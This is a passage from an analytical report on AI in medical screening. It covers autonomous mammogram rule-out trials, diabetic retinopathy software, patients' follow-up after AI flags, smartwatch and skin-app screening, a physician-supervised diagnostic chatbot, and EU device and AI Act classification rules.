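The AI strategy missed 24 cancers, 13 of them in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support. The other 11 were in examinations that the software scored as low-risk, which nobody would have read under the AI strategy. That is about one missed cancer for every 1,800 of the 19,917 examinations that the software cleared. The ordinary readers caught these 11 cancers during the trial, but a programme using the AI strategy would have told all 11 women that their mammograms were normal.

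Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images taken from several angles. Judging from the reported workload figures, the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 low-risk tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The exact ratio is unreliable with so few cases, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis should not assume that the overall figure applies to it.

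Eleven is also a minimum, because if the software gave a cancer a low score and both ordinary readers missed it, the woman had no further tests and the trial did not count her. Waiting for interval cancers, which surface later, would not settle the comparison. Every woman went through both strategies, so a later cancer would count against both.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. But the AI strategy missed 24 cancers in total, so the like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

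Even the fair comparison does not justify leaving the low-risk images unread. The strategy gave radiologists AI support on the riskier examinations and removed them from the others. The 54 extra cancers came from the AI support. Removing radiologists from the low-risk examinations added no detections and lost 11. A programme could keep the AI support and still have someone read the low-risk images.

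A single reader would have found about 6 of the 11 cancers, if each of the two ordinary readers was equally likely to be the one who spotted a cancer the other missed. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two had spotted the cancer in 91% of the 11 cases, or 10 of them. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader wants it, without arbitration. Someone reading alone would have had to look at about 3,300 low-risk examinations for each cancer found. At the average of 39 seconds that PRAIM radiologists spent on examinations tagged "normal", that is about 36 hours of reading per cancer.

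### EDITH

The UK is testing a reduction to one human reader on a larger scale, but not a reduction to none. The EDITH trial is due to enrol about 660,000 women at about 30 centres. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026) that recruitment had begun in Cambridge. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one arm, so all the women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same arm.

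| Arm | What happens | Specialists who read a low-risk mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two specialists read without AI | Two |
| AI as second reader | One specialist reads, then the AI looks for anything missed | One |
| AI triage | The AI scores the mammogram first, then one or two specialists read it, knowing the result | One |

A third expert or a panel arbitrates when readers disagree about recall, and also when a mammogram has a very high AI score. If the AI cannot read an image, for instance because the woman has breast implants, two specialists read it as usual. According to the registry entry, at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. That seems to apply mainly to possible recalls, since the rules don't require a second person to look at a low-likelihood mammogram that its only reader has passed.

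To succeed, each AI arm should find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the control arm, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Both outcomes concern women whom a person or the AI flagged. The researchers will do this first analysis when the trial ends, which is due in July 2029, before they have the data on interval cancers.

The final analysis will come after the women have had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. Enrolment is planned to continue until November 2028, so the complete figures on interval cancers will almost certainly not be ready before the end of 2031. For two years or more, the NHS will probably know how many extra cancers the AI arrangements find but not how many they miss. Making single reading permanent on the first results alone would be a mistake, though there will be pressure to do so if they look good.

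The wait for EDITH should at least produce a firmer answer than MASAI's. Each EDITH arm will have about 220,000 women, roughly four times as many as each MASAI arm. British women also wait three years between screens, so more interval cancers will have time to appear. The trial includes several AI products and randomly allocates one to each centre.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Autonomous rule-out is already authorised in eye screening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the device in the earlier example, in April 2018, and later cleared others, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. A patient with a negative result from IDx-DR goes home with advice to repeat the test in 12 months, and no eye specialist looks at the photographs.

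In the trial behind that first authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. An independent reading centre graded more detailed photographs and retinal scans of the participants, whether or not the software had flagged them, which largely avoided verification bias. The software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

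It therefore missed about one in eight. That rate can't be ranked against the one for AITIC's software, which wrongly cleared 11 of the 198 cancers that double reading found, or one in 18. Double reading doesn't find every cancer, so the AITIC figure leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The 2018 results also describe one version of one product under trial conditions, so they are a poor guide to how current products perform in an ordinary clinic.

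The software usually doesn't replace a good specialist examination. If it did, a sensitivity of 87% would be hard to accept. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, and that 15% of the 1,000 see a specialist each year, roughly the upper limit of Dai and Singh's figure. Even a specialist who never made a mistake would find only 7 or 8 of the 50, leaving at least 42 undetected. If everyone took the test, software with the 2018 accuracy would flag 44 of the 50 and miss 6. That is a much better result, even though the software would also flag about 88 people by mistake and the benefit depends on the 44 reaching a specialist.

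The result covers only diabetic retinopathy, though. A specialist who examined the same eyes might notice early glaucoma or another disease that the software does not look for. Someone who switches from yearly specialist visits to the software loses that chance of catching other diseases, a loss the accuracy figures don't measure.

### The case for leaving low-risk images unread

The practical argument is that there are too few radiologists to read the images. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that the shortfall may reach 40% by 2028. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes the president of the Royal College of Radiologists as saying that more than one in five breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. Single reading can save at most half of the readings, and only rule-out can save more.

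The low-risk group also contains very few cancers that radiologists would find. Evidence for this goes back at least to a 2020 study by Dembrower and colleagues, which *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* reviews. They used old mammograms to simulate a "no radiologist" stream and concluded that software could take over many examinations without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a later Norwegian study of 30,724 old tomosynthesis examinations, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. PRAIM's scenario without human reading also supports this finding.

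Human readers also miss cancers, though some objections to rule-out imply that they don't. In AITIC, ordinary double reading missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found. A woman gains little from a human reader who is tired after a long session and looks at her mammogram for only a few seconds. EDITH will record how long readers work and how many images they read in a batch, which should show whether these conditions matter.

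These arguments are strong when the time saved goes to something that finds more disease. That is less automatic than it sounds. AITIC's AI strategy avoided 39,834 readings, which at half a minute each comes to about 330 hours. It also produced about 220 more recalls. If each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, two-thirds of the saving is gone. (The half-minute and the hour are assumptions, and the extra recalls came from the AI-supported reading, so a programme might reduce them without abandoning rule-out.)

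### The case against

Two radiologists have different habits and lose concentration at different times, so one often sees what the other missed. But if a programme uses a single AI product, a type of tumour that gets a low score in one clinic will probably get a low score in all of them.

Repeated screening is less reassuring if the software tends to miss the same cancers each time. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 slow-growing cancers. If each miss were pure chance, it would miss only about one of the 100 two rounds in a row. If it misses them because of how they look, it could miss most of the 10 again, until they grow or change enough to raise the score.

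A human reader helps only if humans and the AI make different mistakes, and they seem to, at least in part. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers. These averaged about 10 millimetres, and 7 were visible as masses. The 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed were larger, averaging about 16 millimetres, and included more of the subtler signs, such as distorted tissue. The numbers are small and come from a selected group of patients, but they suggest that a person could see some of the cancers the AI misses.

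Accuracy can also change after a programme adopts the software. When researchers ran Google's AI alongside live screening at 12 NHS sites, the distribution of its scores differed from that on the old mammograms, and they had to recalibrate the threshold. Human readers still made every decision in that study, so no patient was affected. Under rule-out, a similar shift would immediately change which women's mammograms were read by a human. A sudden change in the share of low-risk results would be easy to spot, but an increase in cancers among those results would be harder to notice if the share stayed the same. This could happen after an update or the purchase of a new X-ray machine, for instance.

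Technical failures can also prevent the AI from assessing a mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) from reaching the AI, and the software could not read another 1,260 examinations. Human readers saw all those mammograms. A programme that relied on rule-out would need enough radiologists in reserve to read such mammograms, which limits how far it could safely cut its staff.

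The limited evidence on whether some groups fare worse is fairly reassuring. The study of Google's AI found no systematic differences between demographic groups. In MASAI, AI-supported reading had higher sensitivity even for women with extremely dense breasts, at 71.1% compared with 60%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But neither result is about women whose images nobody read, and too few cancers were missed among those women to compare groups. If a minority made up 10% of the women in AITIC, we would expect them to have about one of the 11 missed cancers. Two would be double the expected rate but could easily be due to chance.

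Errors are also harder to notice with rule-out, because no radiologist sees the images that the software scores low. A radiologist who did see them could complain to the programme if suspicious images kept getting low scores. Without that check, the first sign of a missed cancer is a woman with a lump, perhaps a year or two later, and her doctor may have no reason to connect her illness with the software.

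### How the balance differs

For people who would otherwise have no examination, the case for autonomous rule-out is good, provided that the result doesn't discourage them from seeing a specialist when they can. In breast programmes that already have readers, the evidence supports going from two readers to one, but not yet to none. AITIC is encouraging, but it covers one programme and one version of one product, and it cannot show what would have happened to the women who were not recalled. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

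The obvious next trial would give every radiologist AI support and randomly assign low-risk mammograms to one reader or none. If a single reader finds 6 more cancers per 31,301 women, as estimated for Córdoba, and all 6 would otherwise become interval cancers, the two groups would differ by about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference against MASAI's interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000, researchers would need about 700,000 women in each group, more than in the whole of EDITH. A paired trial like AITIC can find such misses with far fewer women, but only if radiologists keep reading the low-risk images while it runs.

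## What happens when the patient has to act on the recommendation?

In the example of 1,000 people with diabetes, the software flagged 44 of the 50 who had more than mild retinopathy. A flag helps them only if they see an eye specialist. Someone has to tell the patient about the flag, she has to understand it, a clinic has to offer an appointment she can get to and afford, and she has to go. Patients drop out at every step, and in several studies far more dropped out after being flagged than a good AI would miss.

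### From the flag to the specialist

*Hearing Screening in Private Family Practice Medicine Using Tablet Applications* (Ceccato, 2025) reports on 219 people in France who took a hearing test on a tablet in about six minutes. The test found some impairment in 59 of them, and their practices referred them to an ear, nose and throat specialist. Only 16 went, of whom 14 had hearing loss and 8 got a prescription for hearing aids. If hearing loss was as common among the 43 who didn't go, about 38 of them had it too. The real number may be lower, since people who already struggle to hear have more reason to go.

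*Are digital and AI screening tools ready for adoption?* (Marso, 2025) summarises this study for the American Academy of Family Physicians, along with others on screening for dementia and heart muscle disease. Many patients could not complete the hearing and dementia tests, and the heart test gave more false alarms in some groups of patients than in others. *Information Technology in Primary Care Screenings*, an editorial by Harris, Kochendorfer and colleagues on the same research, concludes that digital tools work best when they support clinicians rather than replace them. That may be right, but most of the French patients who were referred didn't see the specialist, even though they took their test in a doctor's practice.

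In the 10,000-person example, the AI flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease. The table uses attendance rates from the hearing study and two eye-screening trials described below, on the assumption that flagged people attend equally often whether or not they have the disease.

| Share of flagged people who attend | Cases diagnosed | Flagged cases lost | Cases the AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 10 |
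| 64% (American youths) | 58 | 32 | 10 |
| 36% (Tanzania) | 32 | 58 | 10 |
| 27% (French hearing study) | 24 | 66 | 10 |

At an attendance rate of 36%, better software that caught 95 of the 100 cases would add about two diagnoses, while raising attendance to 50% instead would add about 13. A developer who reports only the software's sensitivity leaves out attendance, which is the larger part of the problem.

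Non-attendance also means the specialist can correct fewer false alarms. At 36% attendance, about 630 of the 990 healthy people who were flagged would never learn that the flag was a mistake. Some will forget about it, and others may worry for years.

Sometimes the doctor does not pass the recommendation on to the patient. The best-known example is the EAGLE trial (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*), in which software read the electrocardiograms of 22,641 American adults for signs of a weak heart. Primary care teams were randomly assigned to see the software's results or not. Among patients with a positive result, 49.6% had an echocardiogram within 90 days if their doctors could see the result, compared with 38.1% if they could not. New diagnoses rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of all patients.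 The flags helped, but about half of the patients whose doctors could see one did not have the confirming test within 90 days. Some of those doctors presumably had good reasons, such as a patient too ill to benefit, and others may just not have acted.

### Telling people straight away

The clearest way to reduce missed follow-up is to tell patients their result before they leave. In ordinary eye screening in Tanzania, a health worker photographs the retina and a hospital grader examines the picture later. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the protocol of a randomised trial there, states that patients typically get the result and counselling by phone after two to four weeks. In the trial's AI group, the software graded the photographs on the spot and a health worker counselled the patient face to face.

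*Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, by the International Centre for Eye Health in London, reports the results of the trial, which included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among people with retinopathy serious enough for referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. Those who attended went after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other group.

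Attendance nearly doubled, though almost two-thirds of the AI group still did not go. The eight-week limit may somewhat overstate the AI's benefit. If the eight weeks ran from the screening visit, people who waited up to four weeks for a phone call had as little as four weeks left to act on it, and some may have gone after the limit. The AI group also differed in two ways, since its members got their results both sooner and in person.

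An earlier trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the delay. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the software flagged 275 of 827 people, whom the researchers randomly divided into two groups. One group got the result immediately, and the other got it only after a human had graded the images. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) puts that delay at three to five days, after which the researchers passed on the result by text message and phone call. In the first group, 51.5% (70 people) attended follow-up, compared with 39.6% (55 people) in the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

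The ACCESS trial in the United States found a larger gap. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to an AI eye test during a visit to their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye-care provider, with a scripted talk on why going mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed the test. The software flagged 25 of them, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye-care provider within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group.

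Reviews often compare the 64% with the 22%, but the young people in the first group had just learned that something might be wrong with their eyes, while those in the second had only been told that they should have a check-up. None of the 18 in the second group who went had diabetic eye disease. A specific warning is, unsurprisingly, more persuasive than a general reminder. The comparison still supports targeted referral over sending everyone to a specialist, provided that the software rarely misses disease.

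Most of the warnings were also wrong. A retina specialist's review of the images gave estimates of 100% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity, which imply that about 15 of the 25 flagged youths did not have the disease.

Leigh and colleagues pooled six such studies and found that AI pathways raised attendance by about 24 percentage points, or one more completed referral for every four people referred. They rate the evidence as low-certainty. The studies differed greatly, and several added reminders or phone calls to the AI pathway, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. Follow-up periods ran from two weeks to a year, which also affects measured attendance. In one American clinic, it was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after twelve.

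An immediate result is possible without software, as Leigh and colleagues point out. A human grader could read the images while the patient waits, if one were available. A service can also raise attendance without changing the screening test. The review *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a trial in rural China in which two automated text messages in the week before an appointment raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9%.

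### Faster work-up in San Francisco

A hospital can also shorten the process so that the patient has less to arrange. In most American breast screening, a radiologist reads the mammogram after the woman has gone home. If it looks suspicious, she must come back for more imaging and often again for a biopsy. Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, tested a faster process at a public hospital in San Francisco, where 92% of patients have publicly funded insurance or no insurance.

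They used Mirai, a free, open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year from her mammogram. They set the cut-off to flag the top 10% of scores, partly because that was about as many women as the clinic could handle. From December 2024 to June 2025, Mirai scored mammograms from 4,145 women and flagged 525 (12.7%).

On one or two days a week, a coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further imaging the same day. On other days, neither radiologists nor patients knew who had a flag, and those women served as the controls. The coordinator's availability determined the days, so this was not a randomised trial, though the women on the two kinds of day were similar in age and breast density. (A university news article, Marks (2026), in *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women*, can be read as offering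 the fast route to all 525 flagged women. In fact 115 were there on the right days and 100 took part.)

| | Fast route | Flagged, ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 410 |
| Recalled for more imaging | 31 (31.0%) | 88 (21.5%) |
| Completed that imaging | 30 of 31 | 79 of 88 |
| Median time from mammogram to completed imaging | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Median time from mammogram to biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |
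| Cancers found | 6 | 10 |

Follow-up was clearly faster. For women who turned out to have cancer, the median time to biopsy fell from 74 days to under 6. It is less clear whether more women completed their tests, because nine out of ten recalled women on the ordinary route did so anyway, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

Radiologists made all the decisions after the AI flagged a mammogram. They judged that 69 of the 100 mammograms on the fast route needed no further imaging. Of the 30 women who had further imaging, they cleared 14, recommended an early check-up for 3 and sent 13 for biopsy. Pathologists found cancer in 6 of those 13.

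The flag did seem to influence the radiologists, though. Chung and colleagues hid the score from them and gave them no marked images, to avoid automation bias, but the radiologists knew why these women had priority. They recalled 31% of the women, while radiologists who didn't know about the flag recalled 21.5% of similar women. Chung and colleagues suggest that knowing about the raised risk and having the woman still in the building may each have made radiologists readier to ask for more images. They also argue that the extra recalls were justified, because cancer was more common among the women recalled by radiologists who knew about the flag (19.4% compared with 11.4%). With 6 cancers in one group and 10 in the other, that difference could easily be due to chance.

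Eight of the 25 cancers that screening found were in women Mirai had not flagged. These misses were much less serious than misses under autonomous rule-out, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the unflagged women lost only the chance of a faster answer. They did not wait significantly longer on days when flagged women went first. The design depends on keeping the flagged group small. Chung and colleagues cite a similar project by Friedewald and colleagues in which a threshold meant to flag 14% of women flagged 29%, which would quickly fill a clinic's spare capacity.

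### Watches

With consumer products, nobody at a clinic makes the appointment, and the user may not think of herself as being screened. Watches that look for an irregular heartbeat are the most common example. A sensor on the back of the watch shines light into the skin and measures how the light changes as blood pulses through the wrist. The Apple Watch checks the intervals between beats from time to time while the wearer is still, and checks more often if the pattern looks irregular. After enough irregular readings within about two days, it notifies the wearer of possible atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke.

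Apple states that the feature does not diagnose anything, cannot detect a heart attack and is not for people who already know they have atrial fibrillation. It also warns that a wearer who gets no notification is not necessarily healthy.

In the largest study of the feature, many people who were flagged did not complete the follow-up. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, followed 419,297 Americans, of whom 2,161 received a notification. Those notified were supposed to speak to a study doctor by video and, unless they needed urgent care, wear a patch for up to a week to record their heart's electrical activity. Only 450, about one in five, returned a patch with usable data. Of these, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it.

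The other 66% were not necessarily false alarms, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and people put on the patch about two weeks after the notification on average. When the watch sent another notification while the person was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. But people without a notification got no patch, so the number of cases the watch missed is unknown, a problem called verification bias.

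Watches that warn of possible high blood pressure have a different weakness. Apple's feature, introduced in 2025, looks for patterns in the same light signal over 30 days. It doesn't measure blood pressure, and Apple tells anyone who gets a notification to take readings with an ordinary arm cuff for seven days and show them to a doctor. This is a sensible confirming test that most people could afford and do without a specialist. In Apple's validation study, the feature notified about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly notified about 8% of those without it.

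Suppose 1,000 people wear the watch and 200 have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch would notify about 82 of them and 64 of the others, so a little more than half of the notifications would be correct. It would miss 118 people with high blood pressure. Someone who got no notification would still have about a 14% chance of having the condition, compared with 20% before wearing the watch. That drop is too small to justify skipping a blood pressure check, but wearers could easily skip one because they know the watch checks for high blood pressure and hasn't notified them.

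### Skin apps and chatbots

The user of a skin app has more to do. She has to notice a mole and photograph it with her phone before the app gives her a risk rating, usually with advice on whether to see a doctor. In *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence and found that SkinVision, an app sold in Europe, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancerous and precancerous lesions. In the studies they reviewed, however, clinicians had chosen the lesions and taken the pictures. At home the user decides which mole to photograph, and the app cannot warn her about a melanoma on her back that she has never seen.

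An app like this can also lead many people to see a doctor needlessly. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection evaluated in a population based setting* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 Dutch SkinVision users with those of three times as many similar non-users.

| Share of people with a claim | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
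| Cancerous or precancerous skin lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Harmless mole or skin growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |

For every 1,000 users, 14 more people had a claim for a lesion worth finding and 42 more had a claim for a harmless one. That is three needless claims for each useful one, which is a better ratio than for most screening flags. But people chose whether to use the app, and those who did had probably already noticed something, so the app may not have caused all of either increase. Claims data also can't show how many users didn't see a doctor because the app wrongly rated them "low risk".

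Chatbots advise users whether to seek care based on their symptoms. A person told to "wait and see" is in much the same position as someone a screening tool did not flag, although this is not strictly screening, because the user has usually noticed something wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

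On their own, the chatbots' underlying models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without a chatbot. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those they received.

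The chatbots in this experiment dated from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher alone. They might not help users much more, though, because most diagnostic failures arose in the exchange between user and chatbot. Testing the chatbots alone would have missed those failures. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse.

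### An AI that withholds its advice

Google has tried a design in which neither the chatbot nor the patient decides what to do next until a physician has looked at the case. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It interviews the patient by text but may not offer any individual diagnosis or recommendation.

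In the interview, the system first takes a history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish them, and finally summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. A second component checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if it finds any. Afterwards the system writes up the case for a physician, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. The physician can read the full conversation and edit any part of the notes. The patient gets no advice until the physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

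Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors playing patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and to a physician with about five years' experience or less. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the write-ups without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

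| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician approved the message, sometimes after edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the reviewed result good overall | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did best on most measures, and the actors preferred it too. Reviewing its cases took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The comparison is not quite fair to the humans, who had no practice in interviewing patients without being allowed to advise them, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates them. An automated rater, and not a physician, scored the diagnoses in the second row.

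The results of the review itself are less encouraging. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. When they disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the reviewing physician had not edited the notes properly. Lack of information was the problem in just 6.7%. The physicians had the authority, the full transcript and an easy way to change the result, but on average they did not improve the diagnoses.

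The physician's review may still be worthwhile. A licensed physician is responsible for each decision, can spot a dangerous mistake too rare to show up in 60 cases, and can add an urgent referral, which was a common edit. Most importantly, g-AMIE sends every case to the physician, including those it classifies as harmless.

But this protection delays the result, and a study with actors could not show how that delay affects real patients. In Tanzania and Rwanda, patients were more likely to attend follow-up when they heard the result before going home. With g-AMIE, patients go home without an answer and wait for a message. If the physician reads the case within minutes, the delay matters little, but if it takes a week, some patients who need a hospital may not act on the message. Vedadi and colleagues measured how long a review takes, but not how long a patient would wait for one.

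### Is ignoring a flag a form of control?

Developers can point out that nobody has to act on a flag. The wearer can ignore the watch, and the woman with diabetes can skip the appointment. This point has some merit, since some people have good reasons to refuse, and a system that made refusal difficult would be worse.

Yet most people who don't attend have probably not weighed the flag and rejected it. In rural China, 86% of patients missed their appointments, but two automated text messages tripled attendance. Many of those who missed them had therefore presumably forgotten, or had not understood that the appointment mattered, rather than decided against going. In Rwanda, men had about twice the odds of attending that women had, according to *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities*. Women seem far more likely to have had less money, time or freedom to travel than to have cared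 less about their sight. In the ACCESS trial, the flagged youths who did not see an eye-care provider were more often Black and on public insurance, but there were only nine of them, so this could be chance.

Under the earlier test of control, the patient has authority and an effect on the outcome, but she usually lacks the knowledge to judge whether a flag is right. Only one in twelve flags is right in the 10,000-person example. A patient who knew that figure and what the confirming test involved could make an informed choice, but few notifications include the figure.

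A right to ignore recommendations also does not help the 10 people whose disease the software missed. They would have to find a doctor willing to look again, and perhaps pay for the visit.

### Where there is no specialist

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, even a patient who doubts the result may have nobody to turn to. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses systems there whose output leads to action without required human review. Its cases are software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, similar software and retinal screening in Zambia, and chatbots on mobile phones in Ghana.

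The tuberculosis software is useful because it needs no radiologist on site. A person with a high score goes on to a sputum test. A person with a low score may go home without anyone having looked at the X-ray, and if the software was wrong, she stays ill and can infect her family. Brown and Yamoah write that some users of the Ghanaian chatbots may rely mainly on the chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor at all.

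They argue that such patients cannot control a process they don't know about. They propose that providers tell patients, in plain terms and in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data, explain what it found, and give them a way to have a human review the result before anyone acts on it. They would make this option for human review a condition of buying any system.

The paper is conceptual and has no new data. Brown and Yamoah infer that patients were not told about the software largely because published studies and deployment guides don't mention telling them, which suggests but doesn't prove that patients weren't told. The Tanzanian eye trial is a partial counterexample, because health workers explained the results in person before the patients left. Tanzania's health ministry has since committed to AI eye screening in several regions. It is unclear whether ordinary clinics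 will counsel patients as carefully as the trial did.

A right to human review also has practical limits where specialists are scarce. Suppose 1% of the 8,920 unflagged people in the example ask for a review. If they are no more likely than the others to be ill, a specialist would have to examine 89 people for a one-in-ten chance of finding a missed case. People with symptoms would be better candidates for review, but they need to know that a low score can be wrong, and the specialist may be a day's journey away.

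For tuberculosis, a second test may be more useful than a second person reading the X-ray. A health worker could send anyone with a long-lasting cough for a sputum test, regardless of the software's X-ray result, without needing a radiologist. This would not work for diabetic retinopathy, because the disease may cause no symptoms until a late stage and someone must examine and treat the eye.

Even patients who try to follow the recommendation can fail to get an appointment. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, identifies the capacity of specialist clinics as an important constraint on AI eye screening. In the example of 1,000 people with diabetes, the software flagged 132, of whom 44 had the disease. If the only eye clinic within reach can see 60 of the 132 this year and takes them in order of arrival, it will find about 20 of the 44. Better counselling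 would then lengthen the queue without adding diagnoses, unless the clinic sees the most serious cases first or the health service pays for more appointments.

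## What do the law and regulators require, and who is liable?

If screening software clears a woman with diabetes who is already losing her sight, several bodies of law help determine who had a duty to prevent the error. Device law governs what a manufacturer may sell, the European Union's AI Act adds duties for manufacturers and hospitals, and data protection law restricts some decisions made without human involvement. Courts deal with compensation afterwards. Most of these rules are written for cases where somebody looks at the software's output, so they fit patients it flags better than those it clears.

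### How screening software becomes high-risk in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or predicting disease. Software that searches a smartwatch's signals for a heart rhythm disorder is a medical device, while the watch's step counter is not.

The manufacturer must then work out the device's risk class. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is Class IIa by default, Class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation known as a notified body must assess the device before it goes on sale. Classification under Rule 11 does not depend on whether a doctor checks the output,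 so software that only recommends follow-up is not exempt.

The class also determines how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats the software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two conditions that make AI high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require a third-party assessment. The Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) applies these conditions to medical devices in a table reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while ordinary Class I devices are not. Nearly all software that screens images or heart signals should therefore count as high-risk.

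Software that only makes recommendations can still endanger people. The European Commission lists false negatives and false positives among the failures that can make AI a safety component. That definition matters mainly for AI inside another product, since software sold as a medical device in its own right already meets the first condition.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a developer cannot avoid these rules by excluding medical use in the terms of service if the marketing presents the app as a way to find melanoma. Consumer products can also be high-risk. A summary of the draft on Mondaq adds that human involvement does not affect classification, because it does not change a system's purpose. That passage seems to concern Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, but neither condition in Article 6(1) mentions human review either. Even in final form, the guidelines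 would not bind the courts.

### Which date applies to medical devices

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also contains an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which high-risk duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
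| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product's own law. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where hardly any of the Act applies and lawmakers are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product's own law instead. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted a single route through device law but did not get it, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

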